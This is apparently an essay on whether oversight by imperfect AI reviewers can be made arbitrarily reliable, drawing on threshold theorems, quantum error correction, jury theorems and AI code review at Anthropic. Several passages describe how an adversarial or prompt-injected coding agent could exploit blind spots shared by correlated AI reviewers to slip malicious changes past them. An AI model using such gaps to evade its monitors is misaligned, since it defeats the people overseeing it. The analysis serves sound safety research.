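# Can oversight by imperfect AI verifiers be made arbitrarily reliable? Threshold conditions and their limits

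## What would it mean for oversight by fallible verifiers to have a threshold?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. Most of its methods use weaker or separate AI models to do some of the checking, and those models also make mistakes. In the 1950s, John von Neumann asked a similar question about computing, which was how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. This is possible if each part errs less often than some fixed threshold. Researchers would like to know whether a similar result holds for AI models that check the work of other AI models.

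### AI reviewers and code that nobody reads in full

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and describes how the team checks it. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change afresh. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each suspected bug, and a separate pass checks for security holes. A classifier determines whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody.

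The reason for all this is volume. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes landing per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the Claude Code codebase in their head. Other companies work in a similar way. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

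Definitions of scalable oversight differ over what the obstacle is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define the problem as training AI well with limited human attention, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Claude Code fits the 2016 definition best, since its reviewers are roughly as capable as its author and people's time is scarce. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to follow. They also know of no documented case of a frontier lab using the oversight protocols from the research literature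 in production, so the code review illustrates the problem but doesn't test those protocols.

The theory's two main roles are the prover and the verifier. The prover, in this case the agent that wrote the code, tries to convince someone that its work is good. A verifier is any person or model that accepts or rejects the work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common set-up as a powerful "untrusted" model and a weaker "trusted" judge. "Untrusted" means only that the case for relying on the model's work cannot assume it will behave well, so an untrusted model need not be hostile.

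A verifier's completeness, β, is the probability that it accepts correct work, and its false-acceptance rate, α, is the probability that it accepts wrong work. The likelihood ratio, Λ, is β divided by α. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of fallible problem-solvers on the fact that an acceptance multiplies the work's odds of being correct by Λ. Suppose a coding agent gets 55% of its changes right and a reviewer has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, so Λ = 4. Before review, the odds that a change is correct are 55 to 45, or about 1.2. Acceptance raises them to about 4.9, which is a probability of 83%.

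Of these numbers, α is the hardest to find out. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewers' findings as incorrect, but that figure measures false alarms, not how much faulty code the reviewers miss. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, gives a better hint in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. He estimates that the company's present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which puts α for the whole set of checks at around two-thirds on those bugs. They were probably hard cases, since they had slipped past the checks of the time, so α on an ordinary bug may be much lower.

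The same α can also describe two different kinds of reviewer. One might make random errors, passing any given faulty change one time in five, so that its verdict may differ on a second reading. Another might make systematic errors, passing the same fifth of all faulty changes every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) covers the range between them with a single parameter, κ. When κ is very large, repeated calls to a verifier on the same piece of work are independent, and as κ falls towards zero, every call repeats the first.

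People who work with AI reviewers disagree about where on that range the reviewers fall. Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrowly focused reviewers do not share biases and blind spots, but he gives no measurement. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the pseudonymous developer paddo (2026) points out that every reviewer in the process Wang describes is Claude. In paddo's own tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts at one coding task, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them each time. These results come from one person's log and concern writing code, not reviewing it, but they are a fair illustration of a systematic error.

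An adversarial component is one whose errors fall where they do the most damage. Clinton's list of threats includes a coding agent that an outsider has taken over, for instance through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), and that then puts a malicious change into the codebase. An average error rate is little use against such an agent. If the reviewers have a blind spot that covers one change in a thousand, an ordinary author will hit it about once in a thousand changes, but an attacker who knows about it will hit it every time.

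### What a threshold condition asserts

Oversight by fallible verifiers has a threshold if verifiers better than some fixed quality can be combined to make the error as small as desired, without improving the individual verifiers. More precisely, let q be the quality of one verifier, for example its likelihood ratio. There must be a fixed value q\* such that, for every q better than q\* and every target error δ above zero, some arrangement of verifiers of quality q has an error of at most δ. The number of verifiers needed must also grow slowly as δ shrinks, typically in proportion to log(1/δ), so that each tenfold cut in the error adds the same number of verifiers.

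The quality q is set first and stays fixed as δ goes towards zero. This makes the condition much stronger than the claim that better verifiers make fewer mistakes, which is true of nearly any system. The error must also fall quickly as verifiers are added. If it fell only in inverse proportion to their number, a thousandfold reduction would take a thousand times as many verifiers. Where the condition fails, there may be an error floor, some error that remains however many verifiers are added.

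Aksu proves a condition of this kind for verifiers whose errors are independent, with the threshold at Λ = 1. With reviewers like the one above, acceptance by five of them brings the error below one in a thousand, and acceptance by ten brings it below one in a million. The total work grows somewhat faster than the number of reviewers, because the coding agent also needs more attempts. With β = 0.8, ten reviewers all accept a correct change only about 11% of the time, so the agent needs around seventeen attempts per accepted change, compared with five or six when there are five reviewers. Tripling the attempts is still worthwhile for a thousandth of the error. But this calculation assumes independence. If the ten verdicts came from one reviewer whose errors were purely systematic, the last nine would not reduce the error.

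### Three meanings of "arbitrarily reliable"

The definition above leaves open what counts as the error. It could be the average error, which is the probability that the system gets a question wrong when the question is drawn at random from the kind that usually comes up. A stricter reading requires a small error on every question, including the worst one. Aksu defines both. A third reading requires no errors over a long series of decisions, which may matter most to someone who has handed a whole stream of work to AI reviewers.

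Two reviewers can have the same average error rate but very different worst-case error rates. For example, two hypothetical reviewers might both be wrong on 0.1% of ordinary changes. The noisy reviewer has a 0.1% chance of error on every change, while the blind-spot reviewer is always wrong about one particular change in a thousand and always right about the rest.

| | Noisy reviewer | Blind-spot reviewer |
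|---|---|---|
| Average error on ordinary changes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Error on the worst change | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chance of no error in 10,000 ordinary changes | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Average error, majority of three readings | about 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| Chance of no error in 10,000 ordinary changes, majority of three readings | about 97% | about 1 in 22,000 |

A reviewer with a 0.1% error rate makes ten errors on average over 10,000 decisions. If the errors are independent, its chance of making none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.0045%. At September's rate, Anthropic's main repository takes in 10,000 changes in about eight hours. If the errors are correlated, the chance of making none can be much higher with the same average. For example, a reviewer with a 0.1% chance of getting all 10,000 decisions wrong and a 99.9% chance of getting them all right also averages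 ten errors.

For a long series of decisions, we can use a simple, rather conservative rule that Aksu applies to computations with many steps. The chance of any error among N decisions stays below δ if the chance of error in each decision is below δ/N, whether or not the errors are independent. An error rate of one in a million per decision is therefore enough for a 99% chance of getting 10,000 decisions right. The number of reviewers needed grows slowly as the allowed error rate shrinks, so in the earlier example, going from one in a thousand to one in a million took only five more reviewers.

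How much the long series matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Wang's team releases changes gradually and can roll them back fast, so one bad change among thousands is often just a nuisance. Bodkin and colleagues describe a case where mistakes are harder to undo. When AI does AI research, a flaw in the code can carry over into a trained model, where it may go undetected and can only be removed by retraining the model.

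### Agreement with the judge and agreement with the truth

An error rate also depends on a standard of correctness. Aksu's definitions assume a set of acceptable answers for every problem. In practice, anyone measuring α has to find out which pieces of work were wrong, and that usually requires someone's judgement. Wang reports that the share of merged changes the team had to revert fell by more than 40% from June to September 2026, while the number of merged changes more than doubled. This is encouraging, but the team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, so faulty changes that nobody has noticed count as successes.

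Most formal results on oversight guarantee agreement with a judge. The theory often represents human judgement as an oracle, which an algorithm can query but not inspect, and guarantees that the output matches the answer the oracle would have given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a form of debate between AI systems, accordingly aims for a training signal that accurately reflects human values and intentions.

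*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking the majority verdict of enough independent runs of a check reduces its error to any chosen level without changing the set of things the check accepts. Repetition makes a verifier more consistent, so if it is more likely than not to accept some false claim, the majority verdict will almost certainly accept that claim too.

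Suppose careful human judgement is wrong on 2% of questions, and a protocol disagrees with it on at most a fraction δ of them. The protocol is then wrong on between 2% − δ and 2% + δ of the questions. As δ goes to zero, its error rate approaches 2%. So a protocol can satisfy a threshold condition for agreement with human judgement and still have an error floor of 2% against the truth.

People also make simple slips, which are easier to deal with. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who carries out each check correctly with probability at least c. If a false statement would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most q, it passes the person's check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With c = 0.9 and q = 0.1, that bound is 19%. Five rounds reduce it to about 0.025%, because the person has a fresh chance to get each round right. More rounds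 don't help if the person performs every check perfectly but applies a mistaken standard.

For some questions, such as whether a reply is tactful, human judgement may be the only standard. Others, such as whether a program counts a refund twice, have an answer even if every reviewer misses it. For questions of this second kind, *Confirmation bias* describes a "dependency trap" in which people want AI help most where expert human judgement is unreliable or hard to get, yet need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

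### Redundancy and its assumptions

The hope for a threshold comes from engineering, where redundancy works. Memory chips correct flipped bits, networks resend lost packets, and disk arrays keep their data when a drive fails. By the same reasoning, if one AI reviewer misses a tenth of all faults and a second misses a tenth of those, only one fault in a hundred gets through.

The same examples also give reason for doubt. Engineers can multiply small failure probabilities together because hardware mostly fails at random and independently, though drives from the same batch tend to fail together. A simple checksum catches accidental damage to a file, but not changes made by someone who also recomputes the checksum. AI reviewers may share their training and therefore their blind spots, and a capable prover could look for the faults that all of them miss.

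## What do the threshold theorems of computing prove, and what do they assume?

The first threshold theorem appears in von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a lecture series from 1952 that was published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he reasoned that because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components, there had to be some way to control the noise.

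Von Neumann's model is a network of logic gates, components that each take in a few bits and put out one. Every gate puts out the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of everything else in the network. Without correction, errors build up until the output has nothing to do with the input. Suppose a bit passes through a chain of gates that should leave it unchanged, but each gate flips it 1% of the time. After 100 gates the bit is wrong 43% of the time, and after 500 it is practically a coin toss. Von Neumann thought this loss of connection with the input was a worse problem than the occasional wrong answer.

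### The majority gate

His remedy is to carry three copies of each bit and pass them through a majority gate, which puts out whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. The majority gate is itself noisy. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The gate's output is then wrong in two cases: most of the inputs are wrong and the gate works, or most of the inputs are right and the gate fails. Adding the two probabilities gives the error after one level of correction:

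f(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

Correction helps when f(x) is smaller than x, which means that d = ½ − x, the distance from a coin toss, grows. One level of correction turns d into (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³). If ε is at least 1/6, or about 16.7%, then 1.5(1 − 2ε) is at most 1, so d shrinks at every level, whatever its starting value, and the bit approaches a coin toss. If ε is below 1/6, a small d grows.

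The table shows how a bit's chance of being wrong, initially 30%, changes over successive levels of majority gates, for gate error rates below and above the threshold.

| Levels of correction | Gates err 5% of the time | Gates err 10% of the time | Gates err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 27.3% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 24.6% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 22.2% | 37.1% |
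| 5 | 7.2% | 18.3% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 15.0% | 44.3% |
| Limit | 5.9% | 14.6% | 50% |

Better inputs would not help the gates in the last column, because even a bit that starts with no error ends up with a 50% chance of being wrong. Below the threshold, the error never reaches zero. It settles at ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))), which is slightly more than ε when ε is small.

Storing a bit is easier than computing with it. Majority voting works on three copies of a bit because they should agree, but a gate that combines different bits may have inputs that correctly differ, and one wrong input can make its output wrong. If the gate fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability x, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3x. Von Neumann therefore put a layer of correction before each step of computation. If correction reduces the input error from x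 to f(x), the error does not grow as long as ε + 3f(x) is no larger than x, and some x satisfies this only if ε is below about 0.73%.

This construction also needs too many gates to be practical. Each extra layer requires three copies of everything before it, which roughly triples the number of gates. A calculation 160 gates deep, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

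### The last gate

Accounts of the theorem often leave out a further problem. The gate that produces the final output errs with probability ε, so the answer is wrong at least that often, however good the rest of the network is. If the gates err 0.5% of the time, a network with a single output wire cannot have an error rate of one in a million.

Von Neumann got round this with multiplexing, in which a bundle of N wires, rather than a single wire, carries each bit. The bundle represents a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. One faulty gate then spoils one wire among thousands, and the bundle fails only if many gates go wrong together.

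Computing on bundles takes N gates side by side, each with one input wire from each incoming bundle. This can roughly double the share of wrong wires, so a restoring stage follows. It copies each wire, shuffles the copies and passes them through another layer of gates, which pushes the share back towards 0% or 100%. Without the shuffle, copies of the same wrong wire could meet in one gate. Their errors would then not be independent, and the stage would preserve mistakes instead of removing them.

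With the gates von Neumann chose, multiplexing works if ε is below about 1.07%. A later editor's recalculation for ε = 0.5% found that an operation fails 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, and about three times in ten billion with 10,000. Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, which needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles 25% larger would have made it 1,600 times more reliable. He concluded that the method was impractical for the hardware of the day, though perhaps not for neurons.

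This satisfies the threshold condition defined in the previous section, since the error can be made as low as desired while ε stays fixed. But the answer is now a bundle, and if a single noisy gate reads it, the error is again at least ε. The theorem therefore guarantees arbitrarily small error only if the reader can tell a bundle that is 95% ones from one that is 5% ones without making mistakes.

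The same is true of simple repetition. Suppose a circuit built from gates with ε = 5% gives the wrong answer 5.9% of the time. Nine independent runs and an error-free count of the results reduce the error rate to about one in 13,500. Even if one of the circuit's own gates could do the count, the error rate would still be just over 5%.

When AI reviewers return a plain yes or no, a trusted count is easy to get because an ordinary program can add up the votes. It is harder to get when another model reads the reviewers' written reports and decides the overall verdict, since that model then plays the role of a circuit's last gate.

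### Exact thresholds and their price

Von Neumann's figures of 0.73% and 1.07% are specific to his constructions. Later work found the exact limits for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that formulas of three-input gates can compute every function if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is above 1/6. This limit is higher than 0.73% partly because the computing step uses a better gate, whose third input is a spare copy of one of the other two.

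Their proof of impossibility starts from the fact that if a function depends on enough variables, at least one must pass through a long chain of gates before it reaches the output. Hajek and Weller showed that when ε is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves that variable's value better than the majority gate, and even the majority gate loses it. The output then hardly depends on a variable that should affect it.

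Evans and Pippenger, in a later paper also called *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a limit of (3 − √7)/4, about 8.9%, for formulas of two-input NAND gates. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1.) They conjectured that no other two-input gates would do better, and Unger proved this in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007). Evans and Schulman extended Hajek and Weller's result to gates with any odd number of inputs k in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (2003). Their threshold is ½ − 2^(k−2)/(k·C), where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1.

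| Construction or type of gate | Tolerable error per gate | Exact limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's triplication | 0.73% | No |
| Von Neumann's bundles | 1.07% | No |
| Formulas of two-input gates | 8.9% | Yes |
| Formulas of three-input gates | 16.7% | Yes |
| Formulas of five-input gates | 23.3% | Yes |
| Formulas of seven-input gates | 27.1% | Yes |

The limit approaches 50% as gates get more inputs. But "reliable" has a weak meaning in these theorems. As Evans and Schulman define it, the output only has to favor the correct answer by some fixed amount on every input, so a formula that is wrong 40% of the time qualifies. The larger limits are therefore not error rates from which one can build a nearly perfect machine. Reducing the error rate to one in a million takes many independent runs and, once again, a trusted count.

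Reliable formulas also need more depth as the gates' error rate ε approaches the threshold. Evans and Pippenger estimate that the depth of their formulas grows in proportion to (1/g)·log(1/g), where g is the gap between ε and the threshold. By that estimate, a formula whose gates are 0.1 percentage points below the threshold needs about fifteen times the depth of one whose gates are one point below it.

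When ε is well below the threshold, a reliable circuit needs only modestly more gates. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, trace to von Neumann the standard estimate that replacing a circuit of N perfect gates takes about log(N/δ) times as many noisy ones to keep the chance of failure below δ. For a circuit of a million gates, lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the noisy circuit only about a third larger.

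Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, prove that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable for parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Changing any single input bit changes the parity, so the circuit has to protect every bit. But they also point to a broad class of functions for which a constant factor is enough.

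### When better gates make things worse

The exact thresholds depend on the rather odd assumption that every gate errs with probability exactly ε. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". Near the threshold, their construction and that of Evans and Pippenger rely on some errors cancelling others, and a gate that errs less often than expected can disrupt this cancellation.

*Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible* (Unger, 2010) shows that, for two-input gates, there is an error rate α below 8.9% at which a reliable formula can be built for every function if all gates err at exactly α, but not if α is only an upper bound and an adversary chooses which gates are better. This problem disappears at lower error rates. For three-input gates, 8.4% is low enough that improvements do no harm.

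The effect of noise depends on how it enters the calculation as well as how much there is. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, designed a computer from threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level. The paper's computer-checked proofs show that replacing each unit with enough copies overcomes any amount of noise in the sums. If the noise flips the outputs instead, copying works only when the noise is below a threshold, which falls as the number of inputs rises.

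For a unit that should output 1 if any of its 100 inputs is 1, copying is sure to work if outputs flip less than about 0.18% of the time, and it fails above 0.5%. At a flip rate of 0.6%, r copies of each input produce around 0.6r false ones in total when all the inputs should be 0, and the unit outputs 1 once it receives 0.5r ones. More copies therefore make the false alarm more certain. A code review that blocks a change whenever any of 100 automated checks flags a problem has a similar structure, so it needs very reliable checks.

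### Quantum computers

Quantum computers have a harder version of von Neumann's problem. Their components are much noisier than transistors, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so they cannot correct errors by taking a majority vote among copies. Quantum codes instead spread the state of one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, over several physical qubits. Measurements that compare these physical qubits show where an error has occurred without revealing the stored state.

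Several groups proved the quantum threshold theorem in the 1990s. The proof can use concatenation, which nests codes inside codes. The first level is a small code that corrects any single error, so an encoded operation fails only if at least two of its parts fail. If each part fails with probability p, and c pairs of parts could together cause a failure, the encoded operation fails with probability at most about cp². At the second level, every part of that operation is itself built from encoded parts, and the bound becomes c(cp²)², or c³p⁴. After k levels, it is (cp) raised to the power 2ᵏ, divided by c.

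The threshold is therefore p = 1/c, which is 1% if c = 100. With that value of c, parts that fail 0.1% of the time give encoded operations that fail once in 10,000 at the first level, once in a million at the second and once in ten billion at the third. Parts that fail 2% of the time give failure rates of 4% at the first level and 16% at the second, so encoding increases the failure rate. Each level multiplies the number of parts by a fixed factor and squares cp, so the total number of parts grows only as a power of log(1/δ). As with von Neumann's bundles, the final answer is encoded in many qubits, and the standard proofs assume that an ordinary computer decodes the measurements without error.

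These proofs can work without assuming that faults are fully independent. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill (2005), in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, extend the theorem to faults with some correlation in space and time. Roughly, the probability that r particular parts all fail must fall off like pʳ. Their proof also lets an adversary choose what each fault does, so long as chance determines where the faults occur. The highest error rate they could prove safe against such an adversary was about 0.003%.

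Google's quantum computing group tested the prediction in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), using the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid. The code's size is measured by its distance, roughly the number of errors needed to corrupt the stored value undetected. Increasing the distance from 3 to 5, and then from 5 to 7, cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14 each time. The largest version used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle.

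At that rate, ordinary errors would hide any rare problem, so the group also ran a simpler repetition code, which protects against only one kind of error but can reach much lower error rates. They increased the code's distance to 29, where the improvement stopped. About once an hour, or once every three billion cycles, a burst of correlated errors hit many qubits at once and overwhelmed the code. These bursts create an error floor in the sense of the previous section, and a larger code doesn't help much if the bursts cover it too.

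An earlier Google chip had a much higher error floor of 1.7 errors per million cycles, which the group traced to a single high-energy event, such as a cosmic ray impact. Extra redundancy had not removed these bursts of errors. The group lowered the floor by finding the cause of the bursts and then changing the design of the chip's junctions.

Later experiments on other hardware have also found that errors fall as the code grows. In 2025 a group at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a distance-7 surface code on a superconducting chip, with errors falling by a factor of about 1.4 per step. A Harvard-led group reported a factor of about 2.1 with neutral atoms, in a test of four correction rounds. Experiments of this kind are not sensitive enough to detect an error floor as low as Google's.

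### Faults in the worst possible places

In the models so far, faults occur at least partly at random. Other theorems allow faults anywhere, up to a fixed number. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* proves one for logic circuits in which a short-circuited gate passes on one of its inputs instead of computing anything. Without referring to an error rate, the theorem guarantees that a balanced formula d gates deep can be rebuilt with a depth of 4d + 10e so that it still gives the right answer if up to e AND gates and e OR gates fail on every path from input to output. With d = 20 and e = 5, the new formula is 130 gates deep.

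The best-known results of this type concern agreement between computers, some of which may be faulty in any way. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the computers as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order the commander sent.

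Three generals cannot do this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports having been told to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can tolerate one traitor by using a majority vote. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants exchange honest reports, so they all see the same three orders and reach the same decision.

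In general, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals in total. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said. Both results assume that messages arrive and that generals can detect a missing message.

The guarantee is absolute as long as the number of traitors stays within the limit, but it disappears beyond that. A hundred participants can tolerate 33 traitors. If each participant turned traitor independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of exceeding 33 would be less than one in a billion. But if all hundred ran the same software, an attacker who found one flaw in it could turn them all at once, and much the same is true of copies of a single AI model.

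Agreement is also a weaker goal than correctness. If the commander is a traitor, the protocol ensures only that the loyal lieutenants take the same action, which may be the wrong one.

### What the theorems assume

Together, the probabilistic theorems rely on five assumptions. The results on worst-case faults replace the first three with a limit on the number of faulty parts.

1. Each component's error rate is below the threshold. This has to be true for every input the component may receive, so no threshold theorem applies to the blind-spot reviewer in the previous section, despite its low average error.

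2. Errors are independent, or at least local. Von Neumann admitted that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he kept to the simpler case. The jury theorem, which makes a similar promise about majority votes among people, also needs independence in its basic form. Local correlations are tolerable if the chance of many simultaneous faults falls steeply with their number.

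3. Nobody places the errors after seeing the computation. Unger notes that some constant level of noise remains tolerable even if an adversary sets each gate's error rate in response to the inputs. But that adversary can only adjust probabilities, whereas an adversarial component can choose when to fail.

4. There is a known code, or a single right answer. A majority gate can correct an error because its three inputs ought to be identical. Two correct programs may look nothing alike, so reviewers have to turn them into something comparable, such as a verdict of pass or fail, before voting can help. It is useful if wrong answers scatter. Tan and colleagues show that for signals with ten possible values, gates can err almost 90% of the time, provided that they have enough inputs and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong values. If the errors all land on the same wrong value, the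 limit drops back to 50%.

5. Someone or something reads the result without error. In a quantum computer, an ordinary computer can do this, since its own error rate is negligible by comparison. Oversight needs a final reader of the same kind, and if that reader is a person or another AI model, their error rate is a lower limit on that of the whole system.

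## When do independent verifiers drive the error to zero?

Suppose for now that AI reviewers satisfy the assumptions of the threshold theorems: their errors are independent, nobody is trying to deceive them, and an ordinary program counts their verdicts without mistakes. Two standard methods can then make the error as small as desired. One is to take a majority vote. The other is to accept work only if several reviewers approve it, and to ask for a new attempt if they don't.

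### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group of voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above ½ and 0 if p is below ½.

The proof is short. Let n be odd and p above ½, and consider one particular pattern of votes in which w voters are wrong and n − w are right. This pattern has probability p^(n−w) × (1 − p)^w. Because 1 − p is smaller than p, each extra wrong vote makes a pattern less likely, so any pattern in which at least half the voters are wrong has a probability of at most (p(1 − p))^(n/2). There are fewer than 2ⁿ such patterns, and adding up their probabilities gives

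P(majority wrong) ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(n/2) ≤ e^(−2n(p − ½)²)

The second step holds because 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(p − ½)², and 1 − y is at most e^(−y). Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent quantities, gives the same final expression. Each extra voter reduces the bound by the same factor, so the number of voters needed for an error of δ grows in proportion to log(1/δ), as a threshold condition requires. At the critical value, p = ½, every vote is a coin toss, so adding voters does not reduce the error.

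Voters whose accuracy is just above the critical value contribute very little. For an error below one in a thousand, the bound gives 39 voters who are right 80% of the time, about 1,400 who are right 55% of the time, or about 35,000 who are right 51% of the time. The bound somewhat overstates the number needed. An exact calculation gives 21 voters at 80% accuracy and about 950 at 55%.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but they call the conclusion that huge groups are infallible an artifact of unjustified premises. A threshold condition is a version of the second conclusion. They also see a tension between the premises that voters are independent and that they are competent. With AI reviewers, for instance, independence is most plausible when they all review the same change to a program, because its difficulty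 is then fixed. But the theorem then requires each reviewer to be more likely right than wrong about that particular change, and an average accuracy of 80% across changes doesn't ensure this.

### Verdicts that multiply the odds

The other approach uses reviewers to filter attempts. For example, suppose the coding agent from the first section gets 55% of its changes right, and each reviewer accepts 80% of correct changes (β) and 20% of wrong ones (α). The table follows 100,000 changes through five such reviewers, each of whom sees only what the previous ones accepted.

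| Acceptances | Correct changes left | Wrong changes left | Odds of being correct | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,000 | 45,000 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 44,000 | 9,000 | 4.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 35,200 | 1,800 | 20 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 28,160 | 360 | 78 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 22,528 | 72 | 313 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 18,022 | 14 | 1,252 | 0.08% |

Each check keeps a share β of the correct changes and a share α of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong by β/α, the likelihood ratio Λ. If the odds are o before any review, they are o × Λᵏ after k acceptances. Aksu calls the rule for a single acceptance the odds law, and it is Bayes' rule written in terms of odds. An error of at most δ requires

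k ≥ log((1 − δ)/(δ × o)) / log Λ

For δ = 0.001 the right-hand side is 4.84, so five reviewers are enough.

The multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent both among the correct changes and among the wrong ones. In the table, the 9,000 wrong changes that get past the first reviewer are no more likely to get past the second than the 36,000 it caught. In practice they may well be more likely to, because they are the ones that look right.

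Aksu compares using these five reviewers with having the agent's own attempts, each right 55% of the time, vote on the answer, which takes about 1,400 votes under the Hoeffding bound. Using the reviewers takes far fewer model calls. An accepted change takes 5.5 attempts on average, and each attempt uses one call to write the change and five to review it, for an average total of 33 calls.

Most of this advantage comes from the reviewers being better informed than the agent. A reviewer with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 is right 80% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 such reviewers is wrong less than one time in a thousand. Because a majority rarely rejects correct work, the agent needs 1.8 attempts per accepted change, for a total of about 40 calls, not much more than 33. The comparison is therefore a good reason to look for accurate reviewers, but a weak reason to prefer unanimous approval to a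 majority vote.

*Maestro Order* (2026), a companion report to Aksu's paper, tests the odds law in simulation. With reviewers of Λ = 6, four acceptances raise accuracy from 55% to 99.9%, using about 17 calls per accepted answer. The simulated accuracies match the formula to within 0.4 percentage points. But the simulation draws each reviewer's errors independently, so it tests the software and the arithmetic, not whether real models behave this way.

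### The cost of rejecting correct work

In the table, five reviewers together reject two-thirds of the correct changes. A correct change passes k reviewers with probability βᵏ, so an agent with accuracy p needs about 1/(p × βᵏ) attempts per accepted change. Since k grows with log(1/δ), the number of attempts grows as a power of 1/δ. For β = 0.8 and Λ = 4, the exponent is only 0.16, so the number of attempts grows slowly.

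With other reviewers, the agent can need far more attempts to get a change accepted. Suppose that strict reviewers accept 20% of correct changes and 10% of wrong ones, while lenient reviewers accept 80% and 40%. Both kinds have Λ = 2, and with either kind ten acceptances bring the error below one in a thousand. But the agent needs about 17 attempts per accepted change with the lenient reviewers and about 18 million with the strict ones.

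Requiring unanimity causes this problem, and a lower threshold solves it. If a change is accepted once 29 of 150 strict reviewers approve it, the error is still below one in a thousand, but getting a change accepted takes only about three attempts, or about 450 calls. More generally, the threshold can be any share of the panel between α and β. As the panel grows, it passes nearly all correct work and almost no wrong work, so the total number of calls grows only with log(1/δ).

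### Work with many steps

Much of the work people want to oversee is too long to check at once, so they divide it into parts. Without checks, dividing the work makes errors more likely. Aksu considers a task that splits into three subtasks, each of which splits into three more, and so on. A solver gets each of the smallest subtasks right 55% of the time, and each step that combines three correct results succeeds 90% of the time. With one level of splitting, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.55³, or 15%. The probability falls to 0.3% with two levels and about one in 40 million with three.

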